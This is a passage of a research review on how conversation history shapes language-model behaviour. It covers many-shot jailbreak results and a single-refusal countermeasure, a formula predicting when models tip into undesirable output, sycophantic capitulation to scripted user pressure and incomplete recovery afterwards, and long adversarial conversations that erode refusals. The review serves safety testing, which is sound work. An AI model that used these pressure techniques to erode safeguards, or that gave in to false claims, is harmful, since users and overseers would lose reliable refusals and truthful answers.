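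Adding examples to the context can be interpreted as temporary fine-tuning. In this interpretation, each example shifts the model's calculations much as a training step on it would, although the weights stay fixed. The derivation is a first-order approximation that assumes each shift is small.

Chen and colleagues tested whether a safe example could counteract harmful ones by adding one fixed exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, after the user's final request. With 32 harmful examples in the context, this reduced the share of unsafe replies from Llama from 63.5% to 4.2%. The share stayed at about that level or below with up to 256 examples. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test, so the model was not simply refusing everything.

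The undefended rates need some caution because Qwen's rate at 32 examples is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in the test of longer prompts, where it reaches 39.5% only at 256 examples. Llama's rate peaked at 64 examples, so more history did not always mean more unsafe replies.

The countermeasure, a single exchange of a few dozen words, largely cancelled the effect of a history many times as long. A summary that included an early refusal but left out the later compliance could have a similar effect, making the model look much safer than it was in the real conversation.

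### Length or content

When a model gives unsafe replies after a long history of unsafe examples, the cause could be the length of the history or the content of the examples. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the length of the context affected the rate of unsafe replies more than the content of the examples did.

Other results show that content matters when length is roughly constant. Anil and colleagues found that examples from one narrow category of misuse did not produce unsafe replies in a different category. Chen and colleagues added a single safe exchange, which made the context slightly longer and the model much safer. Length and content probably both contribute to the change in behaviour, in proportions that depend on the model.

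How much of the effect comes from content and how much from length matters to anyone who wants to use summaries in tests. A better summary might reproduce an effect of content by recording what the assistant did, but no short summary can reproduce an effect of length, however accurate it is. A tester could distinguish the two by adding filler to the summary until it is as long as the original conversation.

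### Gradual change and sudden change

The power law describes a smooth change, but a user who sees one reply per turn may experience it as a sudden switch from refusal to compliance. In the first column of the table above, the probability stays below 2% up to four examples and reaches 37% by 64.

In October 2026, news outlets reported that Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, had found a formula that predicts when a model will shift to undesirable behaviour. Their paper was published in *Patterns* on 8 October, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* (2026). Johnson and Huo first derived the formula for a single attention head, the component that lets a model draw on earlier tokens, in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025). They extended it to complete models in two preprints, *Competition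 for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (February 2026) and *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (May 2026).

The formula compares three vectors, which are lists of numbers taken from a late layer of the model. **C** is the average internal state over the conversation so far. **B** is the average for six phrases that express a desirable answer, such as "The Earth is round", and **D** the average for six that express an undesirable one, such as "The Earth is flat". The dot product of two vectors, written **C**·**D**, is a single number that grows when they point in similar directions and when they are longer. Three outcomes are possible:

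- If **C**·**D** is greater than **C**·**B**, the model gives the undesirable answer at once.
- If **C**·**B** is greater and **B**·**B** is also greater than **B**·**D**, each desirable phrase makes the next one more likely, and the model never tips.
- If **C**·**B** is greater but **B**·**D** is greater than **B**·**B**, the model starts with desirable phrases, and each one it adds to the context moves it closer to the undesirable answer.

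In the last case, the number of desirable phrases before the switch is approximately

*n*\* = [**C**·(**B** − **D**) / **B**·(**D** − **B**)] × e^(**B**·(**C** − **B**))

The numerator measures how strongly the conversation favours the desirable answer, and the denominator measures how much each new phrase works against it. The exponential adjusts for how much attention the model gives the conversation compared with the new phrases. If the conversation favours the desirable answer by 6, each phrase takes away 2 and both get equal attention, the model reaches the tipping point after three phrases. The balance inside the model changes a little at each step, and the output switches when the balance passes zero, provided the software always picks the most probable token.

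Johnson and Huo tested the formula on seven models of 124 million to 12 billion parameters, using questions such as "Are vaccines dangerous?" The formula correctly predicted whether the shift would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases, or 18 of 19 after they excluded two borderline ones.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The physicists compared their score with the 50% expected from coin tosses, but most of the shifts were immediate. In the February preprint, which covers six of the models, Johnson and Huo note that always predicting an immediate shift would have been right in 13 of 18 cases. They also identified the moment of the shift with the same comparison of dot products that the prediction uses, so some agreement is built in. As a separate check, they had Claude label the sentences that the six models wrote. In 16 of 18 cases, its labels agreed with the dot products on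 whether the undesirable answer came first. Both disagreements involved negation, which dot products can miss because "vaccines are dangerous" and "vaccines are not dangerous" have similar vectors.

The larger limitation for safety is that GPT-2 and the other six models have no safety training, so the test could not show when a model would stop refusing. The labels also counted off-topic and garbled sentences as undesirable, and small models like these write many of them. Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, add that attention alone can produce tipping, while a model's other components may affect when it happens.

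In one test on real conversations, Johnson and Huo analysed 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who had reported psychological harm. The best predictor of an undesirable reply was the share of undesirable content earlier in the conversation, with an odds ratio of 4.7, where 1 means no association. An undesirable user message immediately before the reply had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length had an odds ratio of 1.04, which is indistinguishable from no association. Johnson and Huo had published their predictions 11 months before the data became available.

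They argue that this pattern rules out explanations based on length alone. It is evidence against such explanations for these conversations, but the analysis used labels on the messages and didn't calculate the three vectors, so it doesn't test the formula directly. A user who keeps returning to a delusion would also lead to undesirable replies both early and late, even if the early replies didn't influence the later ones. If the association is causal, a summary may be able to account for it, because it can easily state what share of the earlier replies were undesirable.

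### The order of the examples

Most many-shot experiments cannot detect order effects because they shuffle the examples and average the results. The clearest evidence comes from a further test by Chen and colleagues, who moved their safe exchange to different places in the same prompt. Llama gave unsafe replies 58.0% of the time with the exchange at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful examples and 4.2% with it at the end. The fairer comparison is between the start and the middle, because the end position put the exchange after the user's request, which changes more than the order of the history. Moving the exchange from the start to the middle lowered the share of unsafe replies by 15.5 points, and a second set of requests showed a similar drop, from 69.0% to 51.2%.

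Europa Press' *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026) reports that Johnson and Huo asked the same models the same questions, about vaccines, hurting people and self-harm, in two different orders. Every answer was undesirable in one order and acceptable in the other. But reordering the questions also changes how much history comes before each one, and the models' own earlier answers differed too. A strict test would keep the final question fixed and shuffle only the turns before it.

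Even so, the 15-point gap means that a summary that leaves out the order, such as "the assistant complied with 32 requests and refused one", cannot fully explain the model's behaviour under both versions of the prompt.

### Would one sentence do the same?

Many-shot experiments show that text in the context can change whether a model refuses. The experiments involve no interaction, though a real conversation with the same text and role labels would have the same effect on the next reply. But a user would first have to get the model to comply many times to produce that text, and the curves don't show how often that happens.

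A tester could measure the residual history effect by replacing the examples with a sentence such as "the assistant answered 200 such questions" and making the same final request. No published study appears to have made this comparison for unsafe replies, and the result is hard to predict. The sentence contains the most important fact about the history, but in-context learning works from examples, so a model that continues a pattern after seeing it 200 times may not continue one that is only described. The model may even become more cautious, because a statement that the assistant has been breaking its rules draws attention to those rules.

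The tester can use the many-shot curve to express the result as a number of examples. If the summary sentence led to an unsafe reply 14% of the time, it would have the same effect as about 16 examples on the first curve in the table, and the summary would have failed to replace the other 184. The tester could then add a few of the original exchanges word for word and see how many it takes to match the unsafe-reply rate of the full history.

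## Whether models return to normal when the pressure is withdrawn

Many-shot experiments add unsafe examples to the context and measure how the model's behaviour changes, but they never remove the examples afterwards. In real conversations the pressure often stops. For example, a user who has insisted on something false for several turns may admit the mistake and ask the question again. We can't tell from how much the model changed under pressure whether it will then return to its original answer.

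### Hysteresis in magnets and in conversations

Physicists look for this kind of lasting effect by raising a force and then lowering it again. An iron bar becomes magnetised as the magnetic field around it gets stronger, and it stays partly magnetised when the field drops back to zero. A graph of magnetisation against field strength therefore follows one curve as the field rises and another as it falls, which physicists call hysteresis. Two identical bars in zero field can be magnetised differently because they were exposed to different fields earlier, and erasing the difference takes heat or a field in the opposite direction.

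In the conversational version, the user's insistence corresponds to the magnetic field, and the probability of the wrong answer to the magnetisation. A researcher measures that probability before, during and after the pressure.

A user who withdraws a claim adds another message but leaves the earlier ones in the context, so the analogy with a physicist switching off a field is imperfect. Because the model's input is not the same as at the start, it would be surprising if its probabilities were exactly the same. The important questions are how large the remaining difference is and what it takes to remove it.

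### The recovery test

Shnaidman ran this test on seven open models from the Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The test used 500 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 500 from MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions from many academic subjects. For each question, a program picked one wrong option at random in advance, and the user argued for that option with every model.

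The scripted user starts with "I think the answer might be" followed by the wrong option, then is "pretty sure" of it, and finally says it is "definitely" the correct answer. Each message repeats the question and the options, and the model answers each time. The user then backs down, first half-heartedly suggesting that the model ignore the earlier preference, then clearly instructing it to reset the conversation, ignore the preference completely and answer only from factual knowledge.

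Instead of sampling replies, Shnaidman read the probability of each option letter directly. If *w* is the wrong option that the user argued for, the hysteresis gap after a recovery step *ρ* is

*G*_ρ = *p*_ρ(*w*) − *p*_clean(*w*),

where *p*_clean is the probability in a conversation without any pressure. The gap compares a conversation with no conversation at all, whereas the residual history effect compares it with a summary.

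Mistral-7B gave the wrong option on MMLU-Pro an average probability of 0.091 without pressure, 0.915 at the height of the pressure and 0.750 after the reset. The reset undid only a fifth of the increase, leaving the probability 0.659 higher than it was without pressure (95% confidence interval 0.619 to 0.699). Of the questions that Mistral answered correctly without pressure, it got 80% wrong after the reset. But it had answered only about a third of all the questions correctly without pressure, so on many of them it had no firm answer to return to.

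The gap varies widely between models and question sets. It averages 0.303 over the 14 pairs of model and question set, and the largest is 0.734, for the smaller Gemma model on MMLU-Pro. All seven models had a larger gap on MMLU-Pro than on the easier TruthfulQA, where two of the gaps were about 0.01 and indistinguishable from zero. Llama's gap on TruthfulQA was −0.058, so the withdrawn suggestion made the model slightly less likely to choose the wrong option than if nobody had mentioned that option. Among the Qwen models, the gap on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.634 for the smallest to 0.262 for the middle one, but the largest did no better, at 0.272.

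### What restores the original answers

Shnaidman compared the reset with other ways of undoing the pressure. Some keep the history and add a message, while others shorten or remove the history.

| Operation | What the model receives | Pairs recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Reset | The full history and an instruction to ignore the user's preference | 2 |
| Retraction | The full history and the user's admission that the claim was wrong | 2 |
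| System reset | The full history and a warning in the system role about unsupported claims | 2 |
| Self-verification | The full history and an instruction to check the answer first | 3 |
| Neutral summary | Two sentences in place of the history | 11 |
| Factual reconstruction | The question, the options and a note that excludes the user's claims | 12 |
| Truncation | The reset message and the question, without the history | 14 |
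| Deletion | The question alone | 14 |

A pair of model and benchmark counts as recovered only if the gap is within 0.025 of zero and four other measures, including accuracy, are close to their values without pressure. Small and large failures therefore count the same. After the reset, the largest Qwen model did not count as recovered on TruthfulQA, where its gap was 0.037, and neither did Mistral on MMLU-Pro, where its gap was 0.659.

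The perfect score for deletion confirms that the effect comes from the text and not from some hidden state. But an ordinary model could not have scored otherwise, because the prompt in that condition is word for word the same as in the condition without pressure.

The failure of the instructions is more informative. In most pairs, the answer still shifts towards the old claim even when the user admits the error or the developer warns the model about it in the system role. Self-verification scored low, but the prompt told the model to verify the answer "internally" and Shnaidman scored the next token, so the model could not write out any reasoning first. Current models that reason at length before they answer might recover much better under the same instruction.

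Another condition kept the whole history and added a block of text, marked as trusted evidence, that a program had built from the answer key. Average accuracy was 92.9%, up from 36.8% after the reset, and the models chose the user's wrong option on 4.3% of questions, down from 41.2%. So models can still answer correctly with the history in place. This is hardly a return to normal, though. The models were probably reading the answer off the evidence, because they averaged 90% on the MMLU-Pro questions with it, and none got more than 46% right even after deletion.

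### Which part of the history matters

For five pairs with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the pressure one step at a time and kept the final reset message.

| What remains of the pressure | Average gap | Gap for Mistral-7B on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All three messages | 0.462 | 0.659 |
| The mild and medium messages | 0.408 | 0.609 |
| The mild message only | 0.278 | 0.444 |
| None | 0.001 | −0.014 |

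The mild suggestion alone, followed by a reset, leaves 60% of the full gap, so deleting only the most forceful part of a conversation is a poor repair. This first message isn't necessarily the most powerful of the three, because Shnaidman always removed the most forceful message first. If the messages largely duplicate each other's effect, whichever one is kept longest will appear to cause most of the gap.

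The length of the conversation alone doesn't explain the effect, since a neutral history with the same number of turns gave an average gap of −0.007. The effect also doesn't require a tempting wrong option. In the third of cases where the models had found the wrong option least plausible, its average probability rose from 0.0001 without pressure to 0.23 after the reset.

To test whether the models were merely repeating a letter, Shnaidman also shuffled the option labels after the reset, so the answer formerly labelled D might now be B. The smallest Qwen model, the only one in this test, chose the old letter about as often as chance predicts. It chose the old answer under its new letter 55% of the time on TruthfulQA and 60% on MMLU-Pro. Shnaidman concludes that the effect follows the content of the answer. That is mostly right, but without the shuffle the model chose the wrong answer 73% and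 79% of the time, so part of the effect depended on the labels staying the same.

### What a summary replay would have missed

The neutral summary restored normal behaviour in 11 of the 14 pairs, so a tester who replaced the conversation with it would have missed most of the problem. This is a residual history effect on agreement with false claims, which matters for safety, though the claims here are answers to quiz questions.

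Shnaidman wrote this summary as a fixed template instead of having a model summarise each conversation. It states that the conversation involved a factual question and that "some answer options were discussed", with a warning that no user claim counts as verified evidence. It doesn't name the wrong option, or mention that the user insisted on it or that the model may have agreed.

In another control, Shnaidman replaced the pressure with one sentence naming the wrong option, followed by the same reset message. This gives an idea of what a fuller summary would do.

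| What comes before the reset | Probability of the wrong option | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.099 | −0.002 |
| A past user's claim, quoted with a warning that it is not evidence | 0.147 | 0.046 |
| A statement that the option is unsupported or incorrect | 0.173 | 0.072 |
| A remark that some people mention the option | 0.265 | 0.165 |
| The full pressure | 0.404 | 0.303 |

The quoted claim is close to what a careful summariser might write. It reproduces 15% of the gap and leaves a residual history effect of 0.404 − 0.147 = 0.257. The casual remark reproduces more than half the gap, even though it involves no insistence and no earlier answers from the model. A summary that repeats a false claim without marking it as false can therefore introduce a milder version of the problem into a conversation that didn't have it.

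Replacing a long conversation with a summary does not always undo its effects on the model. Ding and colleagues found that compaction does not reliably reset persona drift in long coding sessions.

The recovery test has other limits. Its models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far smaller than current commercial ones. The user follows a script, and every answer is a single letter. Shnaidman also tried open-ended questions and reports that the effects were weaker and varied more between models.

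The cause is also unclear, because by the time of the reset the context contains both the user's three claims and the model's own answers to them. A model that has answered D three times may answer D again to stay consistent with its earlier answers, regardless of the user's claims. Shnaidman acknowledges that the design cannot separate the two causes. Neutralising the model's earlier replies would help to separate them.

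### When a model's own moves carry the effect

A maze experiment shows that an agent's earlier actions can have a lasting effect without any user pressure. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) always placed the agent on the same square but gave it one of two histories. In the good history, it had reached the square in four purposeful moves. In the bad one, it had stepped right, left, right and left again, and made no progress. The agent then had up to 60 steps to reach the goal in each of 64 runs per setting.

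In one version, the agent saw only the six most recent rounds, so the four opening moves soon dropped out of its context. After the bad start, it still reached the goal in only 2 of 64 episodes (3.1%). In another version, the program let the history grow to 12 rounds and then cut it back to the latest round. With the same bad start, the agent reached the goal in 21 of 64 episodes (32.8%).

The agent was probably imitating itself. It copied the pattern in its opening moves, and by the time those moves had left the context window, its own copies had filled it. Each copy then served as an example for the next. The effect still depends entirely on the text in the window, but deleting the opening moves is no longer enough to remove it. The program also has to delete what the model wrote under their influence. Clearing almost all the text at once stopped the copying, while a gradual sliding window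 did not.

This result is about navigation, not safety, but it is relevant to how products shorten conversations. If a model began giving unsafe replies at turn 50 and was still giving them at turn 200, a summary of turns 1 to 190 could leave out the cause. The last ten turns, kept word for word, could still lead the model to keep giving unsafe replies.

### An agent with a built-in mood

Developers can also build hysteresis into an agent. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (Subaharan, 2026) gave a small Qwen model an emotional state that a separate program stores as three numbers. The most important is valence, which runs from negative to positive. After each turn, a word-counting tool estimates the mood of the latest exchange. The program then updates the state and describes it in the prompt for the next reply.

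If *a* is the current state, *â* the new estimate and *u* the speed at which the state is changing, the update is

*u*_new = *μ* × *u* + (1 − *μ*) × (*â* − *a*), and *a*_new = *a* + *u*_new.

The number *μ* sets the inertia. At *μ* = 0, the state jumps to the latest estimate, while at *μ* = 0.95 it moves slowly and keeps going in its old direction for a while. Suppose the estimate is −1 for three turns, then +1 from the fourth, when the user becomes friendly. With *μ* = 0.95, the state continues to fall for one more turn after the change and turns positive only on the fifth friendly turn.

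Subaharan ran a fixed 25-turn script in which the user becomes hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14, and measured the area between the falling and rising parts of the valence curve. The area was 4.36 at *μ* = 0, 6.85 at *μ* = 0.8 and 21.19 at *μ* = 0.95. At *μ* = 0.95, valence did not return to positive in any of five runs. A control that stored no emotional state had an area of zero.

That zero holds "by construction", as Subaharan notes, because the control calculates the mood afresh at each turn and carries nothing forward. It therefore doesn't show that chat models have no hysteresis of their own. The measurements also describe the numbers in the separate program, not how the model behaved. A model without this program could still become curt after a hostile exchange and stay curt, because the hostile messages would remain in its context.

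Such an agent is one of the cases where the visible conversation isn't the whole context. A tester who replays only the messages will lose the mood, but it will persist if the tester replaces the messages with a summary and leaves the program running.

### A reversal test on a commercial model

The closest thing to a reversal test on a recent commercial model involves an assigned character. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated an agent called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. One day the agent began to refer to Paul as someone else. The software had included the description of Paul in the system prompt only on the first turn, though later turns still included the conversation history.

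Fraile Navarro then deliberately removed the description and restored it within the same conversation. Once it was back, the agent spoke as Paul again in all five sessions. In this small test the change reversed fully and showed no hysteresis.

Correcting the agent in conversation worked much less well. A user's message pointing out the mistake restored ordinary conversation in only 13 of 37 affected sessions. Apparent recovery was also often superficial. In another batch, 18 agents sounded normal again, but when Fraile Navarro asked them who was speaking, only one answered as Paul. All 17 agents that had the description throughout answered as Paul.

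The pattern resembles Shnaidman's in that changing the context worked and arguing with the model mostly did not. But losing the name Paul isn't a safety failure, and the agent was moving towards the character Anthropic trained, not away from it as in persona drift.

### Refusals and current models

No published study appears to have run a reversal test on refusals or harmful compliance, or repeated Shnaidman's test on the leading models of 2026. The closest studies measure behaviour only while the pressure continues.

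In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had three open models respond to a simulated user who kept pursuing one of two harmful goals, dangerous medical advice or weapon construction. The share of safe replies fell from 85% to 100% at first to between 15% and 44% about 50 replies later. Over the same period, the simulated user's messages grew milder, but the models' replies did not become safer in response. From about a third of the way through, the safety classifier labelled roughly half or more of the user's messages as safe.

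This looks like hysteresis, but a user can send a milder message without withdrawing the request. After several unsafe replies, a user who writes "and what comes next?" is still asking for the rest of the instructions, even though the message is harmless on its own. Salmani and Lewis make the same point and recommend that future tests measure recovery after partial compliance.

In *SPINE* (2026), Tang, Wei and colleagues tested four current commercial models with a simulated user who argued for a false claim for up to 25 turns. GPT-5.6 Terra either endorsed the claim or failed to correct it at the outset on 65% of the questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 97%. Newer models are clearly still susceptible to pressure, but the study cannot show whether they would have recovered, because each run stopped as soon as the model gave in and the user never backed down. For the models whose reasoning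 the researchers could read, the correct position still appeared in the reasoning in at least half of the cases where the reply abandoned it. A model whose reasoning still contains the correct position may need little encouragement to return to it, though its earlier concession would remain in the context.

*Useless but Safe?* (2026) reports some evidence of the opposite change, from refusing to helping. Models that had refused a harmless request outright became more helpful once the user clarified it.

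It would be simple to test whether a model goes back to refusing harmful requests after the pressure stops. A tester could press the model until it complied, have the user drop the subject and apologise, and then make a new harmful request. The tester would compare the refusal rate with the rate in fresh conversations. The refusal rate after the apology could be lower, because the earlier compliance might make further compliance more likely, or higher, because the apology might make the model more cautious.

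## Replaying a conversation in one message or with parts changed

Shnaidman's recovery test could not show whether the model kept giving the wrong answer because of the user's claims or because of its own earlier answers. Researchers can separate the two by replaying a conversation without the model's original replies. They can put everything the user said into a single message, or keep the user's messages and replace only the model's replies.

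Nearly all of this work measures how well a model does a task, not refusals or other safety behaviour.

### One task delivered in five ways

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025; published at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026) took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. One instruction asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks when Jay will be ready for a snowball fight, then gives his hourly rate, the target and the melting rate in separate messages. The paper compares five ways of giving a model the same information.

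| Delivery | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Whole | The original instruction in one message |
| List | All the pieces as bullet points in one message |
| Piecewise | One piece per message, with a reply from the model after each |
| Recap | The piecewise conversation, then a last message that restates every piece |
| Repetition | The piecewise conversation, with each message restating all the earlier pieces |

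The tasks were writing Python code, querying databases, calling software tools, arithmetic, captioning tables and summarising documents. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It chose which piece to reveal next and reworded it to fit the conversation. The conversation ended when the tested model gave a correct answer or the user ran out of pieces. Laban and Hayashi ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in the whole, list and piecewise conditions, more than 200,000 conversations in total.

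Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived piecewise. The average drop was 39% of the model's score with the whole instruction. With the list, which is a form of single-turn replay, the drop was only about 5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, made the correct software calls 97.8% of the time with the whole instruction, 98.1% with the list and 36.3% piecewise. The piecewise drop therefore came mostly from spreading the pieces over a conversation, rather than from splitting and rewording the instruction. It occurred even though the piecewise condition gave the model an advantage, since the model could try again after each message and any correct attempt counted.

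In a smaller test with 31 instructions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable even in short conversations where the instruction came in two pieces. Splitting it into as many as eight pieces made little further difference. Translation showed no drop. A model can translate two new sentences without revising the earlier ones, but a new condition in an arithmetic problem can change the whole answer.

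### Ability and reliability

Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into two parts. For each instruction, they took the 90th-percentile score over the ten runs as the model's aptitude, roughly the best it can do, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles as its unreliability. Piecewise delivery lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, which left a model's best and worst runs on the same instruction about 50 points apart.

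This division partly reflects how the measures work. On four of the six tasks, every run scores either 0 or 100. Suppose a model solves a problem in all ten runs when it gets the whole instruction at once, but in only three when it gets the instruction in pieces. Its 90th-percentile score is 100 in both cases, so its measured aptitude stays the same, but its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Measured aptitude falls on such a problem only when the model fails at least nine times out of ten. It is safer to conclude that models can still solve most of these problems in a conversation but do so much less often.

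Setting the temperature to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 points when it received the whole instruction at once. When the instruction came in pieces, about 30 points remained, even with the simulated user also at zero. A slightly different word in the first reply can change the user's next message, then the model's next reply and eventually the answer. An exact replay excludes this variation because it fixes all the earlier turns. To measure how often the conversation ends badly, a tester has to run it from the beginning many times.

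### What repeating the user's information recovers

Laban and Hayashi tested the recap and the repetition with two models on the four tasks that have right and wrong answers.

| Model | Whole | List | Piecewise | Recap | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

The recap recovered 44% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 52% for GPT-4o. Repetition recovered 31% and 18%. (The paper's text puts the gain from repetition at 15–20%, which fits only the larger model.)

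The recap result is the most relevant here. Its last message contains everything the user wants, just as the list does, but GPT-4o-mini scored 17.9 points lower with the recap than with the list, and GPT-4o scored 14.3 points lower. The earlier turns must have made the difference, so this is a residual history effect on task performance, measured against a summary of all the user's requirements. A tester who replaced the conversation with that summary would have seen better performance from both models than a user in the real conversation.

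The turns themselves do not always cause the loss. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) applied the same five conditions to systems that search a collection of documents before they answer. They tested ten models and seven search methods on 750 questions that require combining several facts. When the search used all of the user's messages so far, giving the question in pieces lowered the average answer score by 11.7% and raised unreliability by 47%.

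For some search methods, much of this loss appeared when Handa and Azad turned the question into a list of clues, without any conversation, because the search was sensitive to wording. Without this list condition, a researcher could easily have mistaken an effect of wording for an effect of conversation. With other methods, the search found the right documents but the model failed to combine information from several turns. Repeating earlier messages almost closed the gap for one group of search methods, a much better result than Laban and Hayashi had with models alone.

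### Misreading the user or copying an earlier reply

Researchers disagree about why models do worse in piecewise conversations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models remain just as skilled but misread what the user wants. They split the probability of a reply into two factors and add up the products over everything the user might intend:

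P(reply | context) = Σ P(reply | intent) × P(intent | context).

P(reply | intent) describes how well the model carries out a request it has understood, and P(intent | context) describes how well it works out the request from the conversation. In this view, conversation mainly damages the second. When a user gives only part of a request, the model fills the gaps with what an average user would want. The simulated user never objects to a wrong guess and supplies the next piece, which the model may take as approval.

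To test this, Liu and colleagues had a second model, called a mediator, rewrite the conversation as one complete request and pass it to the model that answers. GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7% when it received the instructions whole and 48.5% when it received them in pieces. The mediator raised the lower score to 72.6%, and it raised GPT-4o-mini's from 53.6% to 73.9%. A plain summary of the conversation brought GPT-4o-mini only to 54.7%, with higher scores on programming and software calls but lower scores on databases and arithmetic. A tool that stores and retrieves facts about the user brought it to 56.5%.

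Two condensed versions of the same conversations led to scores 19 points apart. Unlike the other version, the mediator's is a request the model can act on.

The results support the misreading account less clearly than Liu and colleagues suggest. They argue that essential information is missing from the context, but the simulated user has revealed every piece by the last message, and models do well when they get those pieces as a list. The mediator gives the answering model a clearer request, but it also removes that model's earlier replies from view, and one of its rules was to take facts only from the user and ignore what the AI had said. We would therefore also expect the mediator to help if the earlier replies were the problem.

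Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, blame those replies directly. (This is a different paper from the many-shot study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues.) They define contextual inertia as a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even after new information has made part of it invalid. Models often failed to take in new information in both kinds of conversation they studied. In one, the user adds information piece by piece, as in Laban and Hayashi's test. In the other, the user states the complete problem with some wrong values and then corrects them one at a time. Misreading is a less plausible explanation for the failures in the second kind, because the user says outright which value was wrong.

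Chen and colleagues then had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer followed the reasoning of the reply before it. The resemblance was usually strong and about the same for right and wrong final answers, so the models did not seem to copy good reasoning more than bad. GPT-4o also attributed 70–90% of the wrong final answers to mistaken or misleading earlier replies, and the rest to a new error in the last turn.

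These percentages depend on a model's judgement of finished transcripts. The tested model's last answer may resemble the one before because it copied that answer or because it made the same mistake twice. Chen and colleagues made the second explanation less likely by choosing problems that the model solved more than 70% of the time when it received all the information at once, but they did not remove the earlier replies to see whether the errors disappeared.

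The two explanations can both be true, since a model may misread the user at turn 2 and then repeat its misreading until turn 6. But a replay that changes only the model's replies should help only if the replies themselves do harm, because it leaves the user's messages as ambiguous as before.

### Replacing the model's replies

Li and colleagues ran this replay on piecewise conversations from Laban and Hayashi's benchmark. They used five models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, piecewise delivery lowered scores by 0.137 for Luna, 0.164 for Grok and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B, the weakest of the five, so newer models still have the problem. The researchers then neutralised the earlier replies by replacing each with "Acknowledged".

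Over 2,973 conversations, this neutralisation raised the average score by 0.027, from 0.550 to 0.577 (95% confidence interval for the gain 0.013 to 0.041). The gain is only about a seventh of the average loss from piecewise delivery. If earlier replies caused 70–90% of the errors, as GPT-4o's classification suggests, removing those replies should have helped much more. It may have helped so little because the replies also contain useful material, such as a correct intermediate result, which the model loses along with the mistakes.

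The results for individual tasks fit this explanation. Neutralisation raised scores by 0.223 on software calls but lowered them by 0.133 on programming, where an earlier reply may contain a draft worth keeping. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the five models, scored 0.149 lower on average with neutralisation.

The average hides even more change in single conversations. After neutralisation, the outcome differed in 26% of the 1,924 conversations with a right or wrong outcome, although the success rate rose by less than 6 points. Of the 595 conversations that had originally failed, 303 succeeded, and 195 of the 1,329 original successes became failures.

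Some of those changes are probably noise. Li and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, which does not make replies fully repeatable, and they do not report replaying the unedited conversations exactly for comparison. Chance alone would turn about as many failures into successes as successes into failures, so the surplus of 108 successes is good evidence that the replies matter. But the 26% is an upper limit on how often they changed the outcome.

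The researchers ran the length-matched version on a sample of 264 conversations. It raised the score by 0.068, compared with 0.069 for a single "Acknowledged". Both gains exceed 0.027 because this sample is smaller and has a different mix of conversations. The difference of 0.001 has a confidence interval from −0.039 to 0.035, so shortening the context could account for little of the gain. Although the replies were matched in words rather than tokens, and a reply that repeats one word hundreds of times is unusual in a conversation, the test makes a pure length effect unlikely.

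### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues next looked for the replies that caused the damage. They replaced one earlier reply with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it unchanged, and had the model answer all the later user messages again. Then they restored the original conversation and did the same with another reply.

They did this only for conversations in which the model did worse when given the instruction in pieces than when given it whole. On tasks with right and wrong answers, this meant that the model succeeded with the whole instruction and failed with the pieces. On the other tasks, it meant that the score fell by at least 0.10. Of the 977 conversations that qualified, the researchers took up to eight for each combination of model and task, 237 in all. They fixed the selection before they saw any results. They made an average of about six edited versions of each conversation,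 for a total of 1,440.

In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit improved the final score, and in 100 of those, more than one edit did. Among the 157 conversations with a right or wrong answer, 76 (48.4%) had at least one edit that turned the failure into a success. But when each conversation is given equal weight, 57.6% of edits left the score unchanged, 31.5% improved it and 10.8% lowered it.

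The figure of 63.7% describes failures that the researchers had selected, and it does not mean that one bad reply spoils nearly two-thirds of all conversations. It also counts the best of several attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each unedited rerun of a failed conversation had a 10% chance of success, six reruns would include at least one success in 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47% of conversations, almost the same as the 48.4% that Li and colleagues found with edits. The true rate for unedited reruns could be well below 10%, but nobody can tell without running them.

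To test repeatability, the researchers took the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and ran it twice more. In 43 of them, the edit had the same result in all three runs, whether it helped, hurt or did nothing. Many of the strongest effects are therefore probably real, but chance played some part, so the share of conversations with a helpful edit is likely to be lower than 63.7%.

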